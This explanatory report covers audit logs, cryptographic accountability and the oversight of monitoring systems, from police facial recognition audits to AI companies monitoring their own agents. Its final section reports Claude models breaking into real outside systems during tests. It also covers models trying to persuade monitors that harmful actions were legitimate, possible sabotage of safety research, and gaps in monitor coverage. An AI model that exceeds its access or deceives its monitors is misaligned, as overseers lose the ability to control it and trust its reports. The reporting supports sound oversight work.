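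The frequency of publishing roots matters as much as the choice of recipients. Until a root is sent outside the organization, anyone with enough access can rewrite the entries it covers. Hourly publication limits that window to an hour, while monthly publication could give a manager time to hear of a complaint and alter the records before the next root goes out. Witnesses can use a root to prove that an entry has changed, but they can't use it to recover the original wording, which survives only if somebody kept a copy of the log.

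### False and missing entries

None of this proves that the log is accurate or complete. Officer 22 could type "stolen car" as the reason for a search while looking for his former wife, and the log would keep that false reason unaltered.

Officials sometimes forge the authorization for surveillance. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) cites a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had spied on a love interest and forged judges' signatures on otherwise proper paperwork for about a year to continue the eavesdropping.

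An operator can make lying harder by asking for a purpose that another system can check. The software could require a case number rather than just "stolen car", then confirm that the case is open, belongs to the officer, and includes the plate. An officer could still add the plate to a genuine case, but he would then have to falsify a second record, which his colleagues on the case may read. Asking officers' supervisors about the purpose of a sample of searches would catch some of the remaining lies.

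Missing entries are harder to find than false ones. Inclusion and consistency proofs can show that nobody has removed an entry since the last published root, but they can't reveal an event that nobody ever entered. Kamimura's earlier draft therefore goes too far when it suggests that the two proofs together can show that a log is complete. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unlogged event never receives a number. The later draft on refusals is more careful, and states that an AI system that bypasses the log altogether will escape detection. The number of logged attempts will still match the number of logged outcomes if both the attempt and its outcome are missing.

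To find unlogged events, an auditor needs a record that someone else made for their own purposes. If a payments office collected 550 fines from drivers in a week but the log holds only 547 confirmed alerts, three fines have no recorded origin. Police dispatch records, bank transfers and letters that affected people bring can be used the same way. This works for actions that have effects outside the system, but a user who privately looks up someone's movements may leave no trace except in the log.

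### Making the log entry a condition of acting

A stronger remedy is to build the system so that no action can go through without a log entry. Certificate Transparency aims at this. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and a browser can refuse any certificate that arrives without one. This gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them all.

A monitoring system should check that a request has been logged before it releases data or issues a fine. A number plate database could return results only for requests that carry a signed receipt from the log, and the office that prints fines could reject any notice without one. The log should run on another organisation's computers, because an administrator who controls both the log and the database can issue himself receipts or query the database directly.

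A broken log could stop the whole system, which might be tolerable for phone fines but not for a gun alert at a school. Signed timestamps reduce this risk because the log can issue one immediately as a receipt and add the entry to its tree later. Anyone who holds the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke its promise to add the entry. In an emergency, the local system could also act first, store the entry locally, and send it to the log when the connection returns. The log should record each such exception, or staff will learn to claim emergencies when there are none.

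The condition also depends on whoever enforces it. Friendship might lead a database clerk to waive it for an officer, but it wouldn't lead a browser to accept a forged certificate.

### Secret surveillance and the American courts

Everything so far assumes that the auditor may see the entries. Some monitoring has to stay secret for a time, because a suspect who learns of it may destroy evidence. Frankle and colleagues designed a system for one example, court orders that let American investigators obtain people's data from technology companies. The system is for ordinary investigations rather than AI, but a confidential watchlist or a bank's search for money laundering would raise the same problem.

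In 2016, US agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for user data covering 57,392 accounts, and sent Microsoft 9,907 covering 24,288 users, according to the companies' voluntary reports. Courts often seal the orders and forbid the company to tell the user, who therefore cannot object. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts lose track of them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who approved such requests, proposed giving each order a public cover sheet with general details, such as the type of data and the date the seal expires.

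Frankle and colleagues replace the sheet of paper with commitments, the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes. The judge's software computes a short string from the text of the order and a long random number. Nobody can work out the order from the string, and the judge can't later produce a different order that fits it. When she publishes the order and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the order is the one she committed to.

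The procedure runs as follows:

1. A judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The investigators send their request to the company. They post a commitment to the request, with a proof that it agrees with the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and looks for a matching entry on the ledger. Without both, it hands over nothing.
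4. It then supplies the data, and posts a commitment to what it supplied, with a proof that this is no more than the order covers.
5. When the seal expires, the public can ask the judge to open the commitment.

Step 3 applies the rule from Certificate Transparency, with the company taking the browser's role. It would have made the Brooklyn scheme harder, because a forged signature on paper would not have been enough.

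#### How a proof can hide its subject

The proofs in steps 2 and 4 have to show, for example, that the email address in the request matches the one in the order, without revealing the address. This is possible with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a statement is true and learn nothing else.

In a classroom example, you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

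In the version that Frankle and colleagues use, the investigators produce one short proof that anybody can check on the ledger, with no back-and-forth. Setting this up requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. The paper therefore proposes that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and bodies from other branches of government, generate the numbers jointly. Forgery would then be impossible as long as at least one institution behaved honestly and destroyed its share.

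#### Statistics without opening the files

The public may also want to know the total amount of surveillance, which no single judge can tell them. Frankle and colleagues' method lets the courts add up their figures without showing them to one another. Suppose one judge has issued 14 orders and another 5. The first judge splits 14 into three shares, 250, −310 and 74, and sends one to each of three higher courts. The second does the same with 5, using −90, 120 and −25. The higher courts add the shares they receive and get 160, −190 and 49. These totals add up to 19, and no court has seen either judge's figure. A real system uses arithmetic that wraps round within a fixed range, like the hours on a clock, so that nobody can infer anything about the original number from a single share.

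The proposal involves the twelve federal courts of appeals and about 900 judges. In tests on a single computer with made-up figures, the twelve courts took less than 20 seconds to add up numbers from 1,000 judges. A version in which all the judges took part equally needed nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. More complicated questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes in the larger tests. These times are short enough for a report that appears once or twice a year, but the tests provide little evidence about whether judges would use the method.

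#### What could still go wrong

Publishing a commitment reveals that a court order exists, even if its contents stay secret. In a district with little crime, a local gang might guess that a judge's new entry concerns them. The courts could instead post commitments through a regional court, or sign them in a way that shows only that some federal judge did. Investigators could also prove that their request matches one of last month's orders without revealing which one. Each of these steps protects the investigation but gives the public less precise information.

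Frankle and colleagues also accept that no technology can force the ledger to match events. They rely on investigators and companies to expose each other. If investigators send a company a request that differs from the one they posted, the company can see the difference and risks looking complicit if it stays silent. This fails when the two collude, since they can post nothing. In that case, Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge, who should refuse data that has no entry on the ledger.

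That is a weak safeguard for the people who may need it most. Many of these investigations never lead to charges, as MIT News explained in its account of the system. Without a trial, no judge can ask where the data came from. A judge is also unlikely to review the data when a prosecutor spies on a love interest, because the prosecutor doesn't plan to present the results in court.

### Proving that an agency followed its own rules

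The same tools can be used for automated decisions. An agency that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud may want to keep its scoring rules secret so that fraudsters can't adapt to them, and it has to keep the claims private. It could publish a commitment to the rules before any claims arrive, a commitment to the data in each claim, and a commitment to each result. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying these rules to this claim gives this result. If a claimant goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open all three commitments, then check that the rules and data give the result.

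The first commitment is valuable because it is dated before the decision, so an agency accused of singling somebody out can't write a rule afterwards to explain what it did. A similar method can protect random inspections. An agency that makes the draw in private could repeat it until a critic's name came up. It can't do this if the random seed combines a number it committed to in advance with one it doesn't control, such as the result of a public lottery.

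*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the approach to cases in which the rules are classified. A zero-knowledge proof could show that officials had followed a law that the public is not allowed to read. This is better than taking their word for it, but it doesn't show whether the public would accept the law.

The objection applies to open rules too. Joshua Kroll and colleagues had argued that technical tools can do more than transparency to make algorithms fair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Kim replied that bias often comes from society rather than from the code, so no constraint on the decision process can guarantee that the results won't discriminate. If police have stopped one group more often for years, a rule that scores people by their past stops will treat that group worse, even if it is applied the same way to everyone.

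Zero-knowledge proofs would not have exposed Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations either. Each proof would have been valid because the computer system always followed its program, but the program no longer matched the law.

### Logs as a danger to privacy

A log detailed enough to expose a misused search also lists the people police have searched for. It may contain photographs of people who did nothing wrong, records of their movements and suspicions about them, all in one place. The log records how many seconds each reviewer spends on an image, which an employer could use to push staff to work faster.

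Operators sometimes try to solve this by storing hashes instead of names or plates, which barely helps when the information is short. An ordinary computer can hash all 17.6 million possible plates of three letters and three digits in well under a minute and look for a match. Kamimura describes the same attack on logs that hold hashes of users' requests. If the operator adds a long random number to each plate before hashing it and keeps the numbers somewhere else, the attack fails and the entry becomes a commitment like the judge's.

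Data protection rules often require an operator to erase personal details, but a tamper-evident log is meant to reveal any erasure. The operator can satisfy both requirements by putting only commitments in the log's Merkle tree and storing the encrypted details outside it. To erase an entry, the operator destroys its encryption key and the random number used in its commitment. The commitment left in the tree is then a meaningless string, and all the inclusion and consistency proofs still work.

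Once the key is gone, nobody can reconstruct the decision. Kamimura suggests keeping entries for at least six months where logging is voluntary, two years where a regulator is involved, and five where the stakes are highest. Six months would be too short for many enforcement systems. In the Australian case, lawyers raised the problem about seventeen months after the cancellations became unlawful. If records had been kept for only six months, those from roughly the first eleven months would already have been deleted.

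Access to the log should also be limited. An auditor who studies patterns in reviewers' decisions rarely needs drivers' names, and an appeal officer needs only one entry. The system should record each time someone reads the log, because an officer who can't search the camera database might otherwise look through other people's searches undetected.

### The unfinished standard for AI logs

Operators that want a common log format have little to follow so far. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. National standards bodies voted on a draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported in June 2026 that the standard had reached the final draft stage and that a European companion, EN 18229-1, had gone out for comment, so neither was finished.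 DIN, the German standards body, lists the German version as a project. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition, though the page still shows the draft at an earlier stage.

According to VDE, the 2025 draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated checks of performance or safety, and human intervention. Logs should include detailed information about errors, such as what failed, what the system tried next and whether it notified anyone, with timestamps and, where privacy permits, the identity of users. The draft also covers storage, backups, and who may read, write or delete entries. It does not impose a fixed format, but an annex offers a sample structure that operators can adapt.

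These requirements suit an engineer who wants to know why a system crashed. The woman on the motorway had a different problem, because every component worked as designed. VDE's summary lists no field for the stated purpose of a search or for a reviewer's reasons, so a vendor might meet the standard with a log from which no one could work out why she was fined. An agency buying a camera system now would do better to write the fields it needs into the contract and, before paying, ask the vendor to reconstruct a few test decisions from the log alone.

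## Who examines the records

The log of officer 22's searches will expose him only if somebody reads it, doubts his stated reason and is willing to act on that doubt. That person could work for the police force, a regulator or a separate body that keeps the records, or could be a member of the public. An audit is independent only if the operator does not control the auditor, so the force's own audit team can't provide an independent audit, however honest its staff are.

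### Four kinds of auditor

Internal auditors know the system well and can look at it every day. Queensland audits its camera model weekly, and an outside body is unlikely to match that. But an internal auditor who finds something embarrassing has to report it to the people it embarrasses, who may decide not to tell anyone else.

A regulator can publish its findings and often has legal power to demand changes. It also sees many operators, so it can tell whether a fault is unusual. However, it visits rarely and checks only a selection of records, so it will probably miss a single false search.

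A separate record-keeper handles every request as it comes in. It can refuse a request that breaks the rules, and the operator can't secretly edit its records. It usually has to work with very little information about each request to avoid becoming a second surveillance agency.

Journalists, academics and other members of the public are the hardest examiners for an operator to control, but they can examine only what the operator publishes or is legally required to release. For example, reporters examined search logs from Flock, an American network of number plate cameras.

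| Auditor | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low | Full and continuous | Knows the system, may share its designers' assumptions | Whatever managers allow |
| Regulator | High, if the government cannot direct it | Broad in law, brief in practice | Strong on law, less certain on technology | Orders and fines |
| Separate record-keeper | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Every request, but few details | Narrow | Can block a request |
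| Public | Highest | Only released records | Anything from none to world-class | None directly, but can go to the press or a court |

Liberty, a British civil liberties group, argues that an oversight body needs independence from government and the police, proper funding and expertise, unobstructed access to information, and power to enforce the rules. It adds that the body must publish what it finds. A court or a newspaper can act on a published finding even if the oversight body can't.

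### Fujii's independent Recorder

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has designed a system around a separate record-keeper, for streets with enough cameras to follow people and vehicles continuously. His *Smartphone-Based Sensing Network for Emergency Detection* (2026) applies the same design to phones and treats misuse by authorised insiders as the core problem. Passwords and encryption keep hackers out, but they don't stop misuse by an officer who has a password.

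Fujii calls the design the Verifiable Record of AI Output, or VRAIO. It leaves the operator free to feed the AI system any data and process it in any way, and controls only what comes out. *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out its parts, and Zorz (2026), in *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, describes how a city would use it:

1. Lawmakers, after public debate, write rules on what may leave the system, for what purpose, how thoroughly anonymised and to whom. A government agency supervises them.
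2. The city runs its cameras and AI behind an outbound firewall, a barrier that holds back every output. An independent body called the Recorder controls the firewall.
3. When the operator wants to release something, it declares which cameras and what period the output covers, and what it is for.
4. The Recorder compares this declaration with the rules, and opens the firewall if it fits. The Recorder has no decryption keys, so it sees the label on the footage but never the footage.
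5. It writes the declaration and its decision to a tamper-evident ledger, which citizens and outside bodies can inspect once personal details have gone.
6. Auditors choose some releases at random and without warning. The operator has to decrypt these, and the auditors compare them with the declarations.
7. Anyone behind a false declaration faces administrative penalties, criminal liability and public exposure. People who report violations can earn large rewards.

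An AI system that receives output from a VRAIO system must also join the scheme. Otherwise, the police could obtain footage for an approved purpose and pass it on for another. Fujii proposes approving certain kinds of output in advance for uses that can't wait, such as self-driving cars.

Denying the Recorder access to the footage avoids the need for someone to audit its staff, who could otherwise misuse their view of every street. The disadvantage is that the Recorder must accept each declaration without verifying it.

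#### Where the design can fail

Fujii admits that the Recorder can't detect a false declaration. In his example, an operator asks for footage to look for a missing child and then uses it for something else. The Recorder approves the request because the declared purpose is allowed, and only a spot check can reveal the lie.

The spot check would miss some lies too, because footage of a car doesn't show whether officer 22's stated reason for wanting the footage was true. Fujii's *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* (2026) therefore proposes checking declared facts against authoritative records.

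A second gap is that someone could get data out without passing through the firewall. The ledger would then have no entry to audit, and the city would have to rely on ordinary security to notice. This risk depends largely on where the city puts the firewall. An officer who reads a result on a control-room screen can remember it after he leaves, so that screen should count as outside the firewall and need its own declaration.

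The operators might also capture the Recorder, which would deal with the same city officials every day and might depend on them for money. Fujii has no existing institution in mind for the job, but he suggests a judicial body, or one between the courts and the administration, with several parties overseeing it. Outside copies of the ledger would reveal any rewriting, and readers might notice if the Recorder never refused anyone.

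Finally, the rules may be unjust. If a city adopts discriminatory rules, VRAIO may enforce them as written, much as Australia's benefits computer carried out unlawful cancellations.

The design also does little about errors. If the AI system mistakes one man for another, the operator can truthfully declare that it is sending the police a match for a wanted person, and the Recorder will let the wrong man's name through, so a city would still need people to verify alerts. VRAIO is still a proposal, and nobody has measured how many false declarations its auditors would catch.

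### When audits deter misuse

Fujii told Zorz that no single audit rate or penalty suits every case. His test is that the expected cost of misuse, to someone who might be caught and punished, should exceed the expected benefit. This can be written as:

a × d × P > G

Here a is the share of releases that auditors check, d is the chance that they recognise misuse in a release they check, P is the penalty, and G is the gain from misuse.

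Suppose that following his former wife is worth £1,000 to officer 22. Auditors check 1% of releases and recognise 80% of the false declarations they look at. They therefore catch 0.8% of misuse, or one case in 125, so the penalty must exceed £125,000 to deter him. Few officers could pay a fine of that size, though dismissal and a lost pension might cost them as much.

With a 10% audit rate, a penalty just above £12,500 would be enough. Auditors can get much of this benefit with less than ten times the work by keeping the random 1% and adding requests that look odd, such as five searches for one plate under five different case numbers. The random checks have to continue because officers may learn which patterns attract attention.

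The formula describes a single misuse. If the officer makes 100 false requests and auditors choose which requests to check at random, they have about a 55% chance of catching at least one, so they are much more likely to detect repeated misuse than a single false request. The formula also assumes that the person who gains from the misuse bears the penalty. If a regulator fines the police force, the money comes from the public budget and officer 22 may lose nothing.

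#### Perceived risk

A tenfold rise in the audit rate and a tenfold rise in the penalty are probably not equivalent to a person deciding whether to misuse a system, although they are equivalent in the formula. Officer 22 doesn't know the audit rate, so he acts on his guess. If he thinks auditors check one release in a thousand, a £125,000 penalty will deter him only from misuse worth less than £100 to him.

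His guess will depend partly on what he sees around him. With a 1% audit rate, 124 out of 125 misuses have no consequences, so nearly everyone who tries it once will learn that it is safe, and may tell colleagues. With a 10% audit rate, auditors catch about one misuse in twelve. The expected penalty can be the same at both rates, but at 10% an officer is far more likely to know somebody who lost his job.

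Very heavy penalties can also weaken the audit. A supervisor who would have to end a colleague's career over one search may accept a poor excuse instead, which lowers d. An operator should therefore raise the audit rate first. After each round, it should also tell staff how many requests the auditors checked and what happened to the people they caught.

Deterrence works only on people who know they are breaking the rules, so it doesn't stop a reviewer from confirming a wrong match they believe is right.

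### The audits of British police facial recognition

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live use, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers. In retrospective use, an investigator takes an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, and searches a database for similar faces.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has been auditing both. It began with forces that had adopted the technology early (ICO, 2025). The ICO can impose an audit by issuing a formal notice, but South Wales and Gwent agreed to theirs, as did Essex (ICO, *Essex Police*, 2026) and West Yorkshire (ICO, *West Yorkshire Police*, 2026).

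Consent makes cooperation easier but removes surprise, so these audits are a poor test of whether officers misuse the system on an ordinary day. Fujii's spot checks are meant to test that.

#### South Wales and Gwent

The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) describes the first audit, in which auditors read selected policies and records, interviewed selected staff and watched demonstrations. They gave both live and retrospective use a "high" assurance rating, though the live rating applied only to South Wales. They made 17 recommendations, none urgent.

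Most of the key gaps concerned paperwork. The core records for live facial recognition did not give retention periods accurately and consistently. For retrospective searches, information about how long the police keep the data was not always where the documents indicated. Both sets of documents needed more regular review and better version control. These faults matter because an auditor can't say whether a search broke a policy without knowing which version was in force at the time.

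The ICO also found good practice. South Wales Police could show that it had lawfully obtained its watchlist images, and the two forces reviewed every retrospective search afterwards, though they used internal auditors.

It is easy to read too much into a "high" rating. The auditors watched a pilot of a third tool, which lets an officer start a search on the spot, but gave only informal feedback because it was so new. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from MCTD, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, examined three police deployments, including an earlier version of the same idea, a South Wales trial of facial recognition on officers' phones in 2021 and 2022. All three failed the audit's minimum ethical and legal standards, partly because they were so broad that they may have infringed privacy rights.

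The two audits don't necessarily contradict each other. They covered different years and partly different tools, and the Cambridge researchers applied human rights and ethical standards as well as asking how data was handled. But an operator that wants a good result could choose the more lenient standard, so readers need to know what an auditor was asked to judge.

The ICO's scope included fairness and accuracy, but auditors can't establish how often software misidentifies people of different ethnicities by reading policies and watching demonstrations. In December 2025, four months after the first audit, the Home office, the UK's interior ministry, reported that an algorithm police used for retrospective facial recognition was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly return people from certain demographic groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in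 Facial Recognition Rollouts* quotes the ICO as asking for "urgent clarity". South Wales and Gwent may not have used that algorithm, but the ICO evidently needed someone else's tests to learn about the problem.

#### Essex

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had identified risks of inaccuracy and bias and paused live facial recognition before the regulator arrived. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that an academic study had found the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities.

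The public learned of the pause from the ICO. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* dates the force's last deployment to 26 August and the audit to November, and the ICO published its account the following March. Essex looked for a fault and paused, as internal oversight is supposed to do. But for about seven months after the last deployment, people the cameras had flagged had no public finding to cite in a complaint.

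Biometric Update also describes a technical evaluation that found no statistically significant effect of ethnicity or gender, although detection rates ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men. A real difference can fail a significance test if the sample is small, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. An auditor without statistical training could easily take the lack of a significant effect as proof that the system treats everyone alike.

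In the same evaluation, the false positive rate varied with the size of the watchlist, which the operator sets. The rate was 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the list and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. An auditor who knows the software but not the size of the watchlist could be wrong about the error rate by a factor of ten.

#### Five forces and 107 recommendations

In August 2026 the ICO published its overall findings. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, reports that it had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted in full or in part. Compliance was inconsistent. The ICO wanted improvement in:

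- senior oversight, accountability and training;
- staff's understanding of their own responsibilities;
- records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it;
- the sources of images for retrospective searches, and how long forces keep them;
- checks on accuracy and bias.

If the total includes the 17 recommendations for South Wales and Gwent, the other three forces received 90, an average of 30 each. That suggests the first audit was unusually favourable, but the comparison is rough because the ICO tailors each audit to the force and warns against comparing its reports.

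The weak record-keeping limits all the other findings. If a force hasn't recorded who received an image, no auditor can later confirm that only the right people did. A force that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it, and a force that accepts one in part may leave out the difficult part.

#### What police inspectors added

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported in November 2026 on how investigators used the results of retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays The Guardian's account, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". A match is a reason to make further enquiries, and the inspectors found that some investigators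 hadn't made enough. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. Such pictures make a reliable match less likely, and a later reviewer may never see how poor the original was. Like the ICO, the inspectors found a problem with retention, in their case that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

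The inspectorate's expertise is in police work, and it found faults there that a review of data protection documents could easily miss. Auditors, like second reviewers, are most useful when they look at different evidence.

#### The Metropolitan Police

Courts can also examine a monitoring system, usually because somebody has sued. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, from London's Metropolitan Police, reports that the court found the force's policy compatible with human rights law, with clear and effective safeguards. The judge in such a case decides whether the policy is lawful, but doesn't check the search logs to see whether officers follow it.

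The ICO, which might have looked more closely, had also proposed an audit of the force, where public interest was probably greatest. The parties postponed the audit because of the court case.

The regulator does have stronger tools, including fines and enforcement notices that order an organisation to correct a breach (ICO, 2026). *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, an outside company's platform. The notice did not concern facial recognition, but it shows that the ICO is prepared to order a large police force to change.

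### The planned British watchdog

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would replace what it called a patchwork of existing rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for a law covering the use of facial recognition and similar technologies by the police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

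The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that police could use facial recognition only where its use is proportionate and intelligence suggests that wanted people may be present. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. A statutory code would set detailed rules for the police, with a separate code for shops and other businesses. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

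An injunction would be a powerful remedy for a biased algorithm, but too drastic for a force that keeps custody images for too long. If the new body has nothing between a recommendation and an injunction, forces will know that it is unlikely to act on ordinary failings and will expect almost no penalty for them. The body therefore needs smaller penalties that it can use often, or a clear arrangement for the ICO to impose them.

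The government intends to build on the office of William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. He supports the plan but wants much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he argues that oversight must include powers of audit, inspection and compliance. He asks which safeguards Parliament will put in the law itself and which it will leave to the code. Safeguards in the law are likely to last longer, since a code is usually easier to change. He also asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and how the rules will be enforced on businesses.

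Webster's question about who decides is partly about independence. The Home Office is paying to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, and it would also write the police code, in consultation with the new regulator. A department that has invested so much in the technology may be slow to give a regulator the power to stop its use. Webster had not yet seen the bill when he commented.

Access to the records is just as important. The government's earlier *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed a body that could both set standards and investigate misuse. To investigate officer 22, its staff would need to open individual search logs and compare them with case files without waiting for the force's consent.

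Webster hopes that a single body will simplify a cluttered system of regulation. It would help members of the public who don't know where to complain. But the ICO and the police inspectorate found different faults because they looked in different places, and a merged body could miss some faults unless it keeps both kinds of specialist. Webster also calls for clear coordination with other regulators to avoid duplication and gaps.

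He also asks whether the body will have adequate resources. The ICO published audits of five police forces in about a year. At that pace, auditing all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales would take roughly nine years.

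## Oversight of systems that monitor AI

AI companies, like police forces, run large monitoring systems, including some that monitor customers and others that monitor the companies' own AI models. The companies mostly choose their own auditors and decide what those auditors may see, whereas Britain's data protection regulator can impose an audit on a police force that refuses one.

### Monitoring customers and models

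OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looks for misuse with "automated tools and human investigations", according to a company statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy, company* (2026). Software flags an account, and investigators decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. Camera fines follow a similar sequence, but here the evidence is a private conversation, and one company makes the rules, runs the monitor and imposes the ban.

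Companies monitor their own models because many now work as agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists several layers of protection. Software scans records of the agents' work afterward. Blocking classifiers sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic also confines some agents to sealed-off computing environments called sandboxes, and proposed code changes go through review.

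A blocking classifier acts too fast for a person to take part. Scanning afterwards leaves time for human review, but the harm may already have happened. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Most of the delay came after human review began, so faster detection would have helped little.

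Reviewers of AI agents should be able to pause a run while they decide what to do. A company can set a much lower threshold for interrupting its own software than for acting against a customer, because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time, while a mistaken ban or police report harms a person.

### Too much for people to read

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

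Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work). After finding the fourth, it widened the search to roughly 481 million. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

Reading the 9.2 million at one minute each would take about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 90 people. Reading all 481 million would take about 4,600 people a year. At this scale an AI model has to be the first reviewer, and people see only what it passes on. Real incidents are also so rare that even a tiny false positive rate would produce more false alarms than the staff could review.

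When Claude checks Claude's transcripts, it may overlook whatever it would overlook in its own work. The wider search did find all four known incidents again, and found nothing else as serious. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff noticed the batch while assembling files for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, before the reviewers had read anything.

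Other gaps lasted longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the company's other disclosures. Careful review of alerts can't make up for such gaps, because unmonitored activity produces no alerts to review.

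Outsiders also have little chance of noticing them. A driver knows whether she was holding a phone and can say so, but when an AI agent misbehaves inside a company, nearly all the evidence may be on that company's computers, and nobody outside may know that anything happened.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's account of its own safeguards in October 2026. Their paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examines the argument that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the researchers changed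 none of their conclusions before publication.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the reviewers agreed the risk was low as of 15 July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. Such a conclusion may no longer hold once the company builds a more capable model, even if its monitors work exactly as before.

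Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The reviewers considered the benchmark a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself. It left out, for example, attempts to convince a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models have since made in real incidents. The reviewers recommended attacking the whole monitoring system, which would test the people who receive the alerts as well as the software.

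The internal report also contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, including examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading these examples, the reviewers thought that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

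It makes sense that examples had this effect, because a past case shows what a monitor caught, how quickly, and what people did next, while a description explains what it is meant to catch. Someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view and had no way to know it.

METR had already found that a company's conclusion can be right even if its evidence is poor. In its May 2026 review of another part of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR's own tests of the model helped persuade it. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no".

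### What outside reviewers need to see

A reviewer who has only a company's report can check its reasoning but can't count what the monitors failed to cover. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a deeper examination that lasted three weeks in July and August. The two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitor's settings and written instructions. They also interviewed about a dozen staff.

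METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Even with access to the code, the researchers could not tell whether the monitor left out 6% of the traffic or 25%, which suggests that OpenAI lacked a simple record of what the monitor covered.

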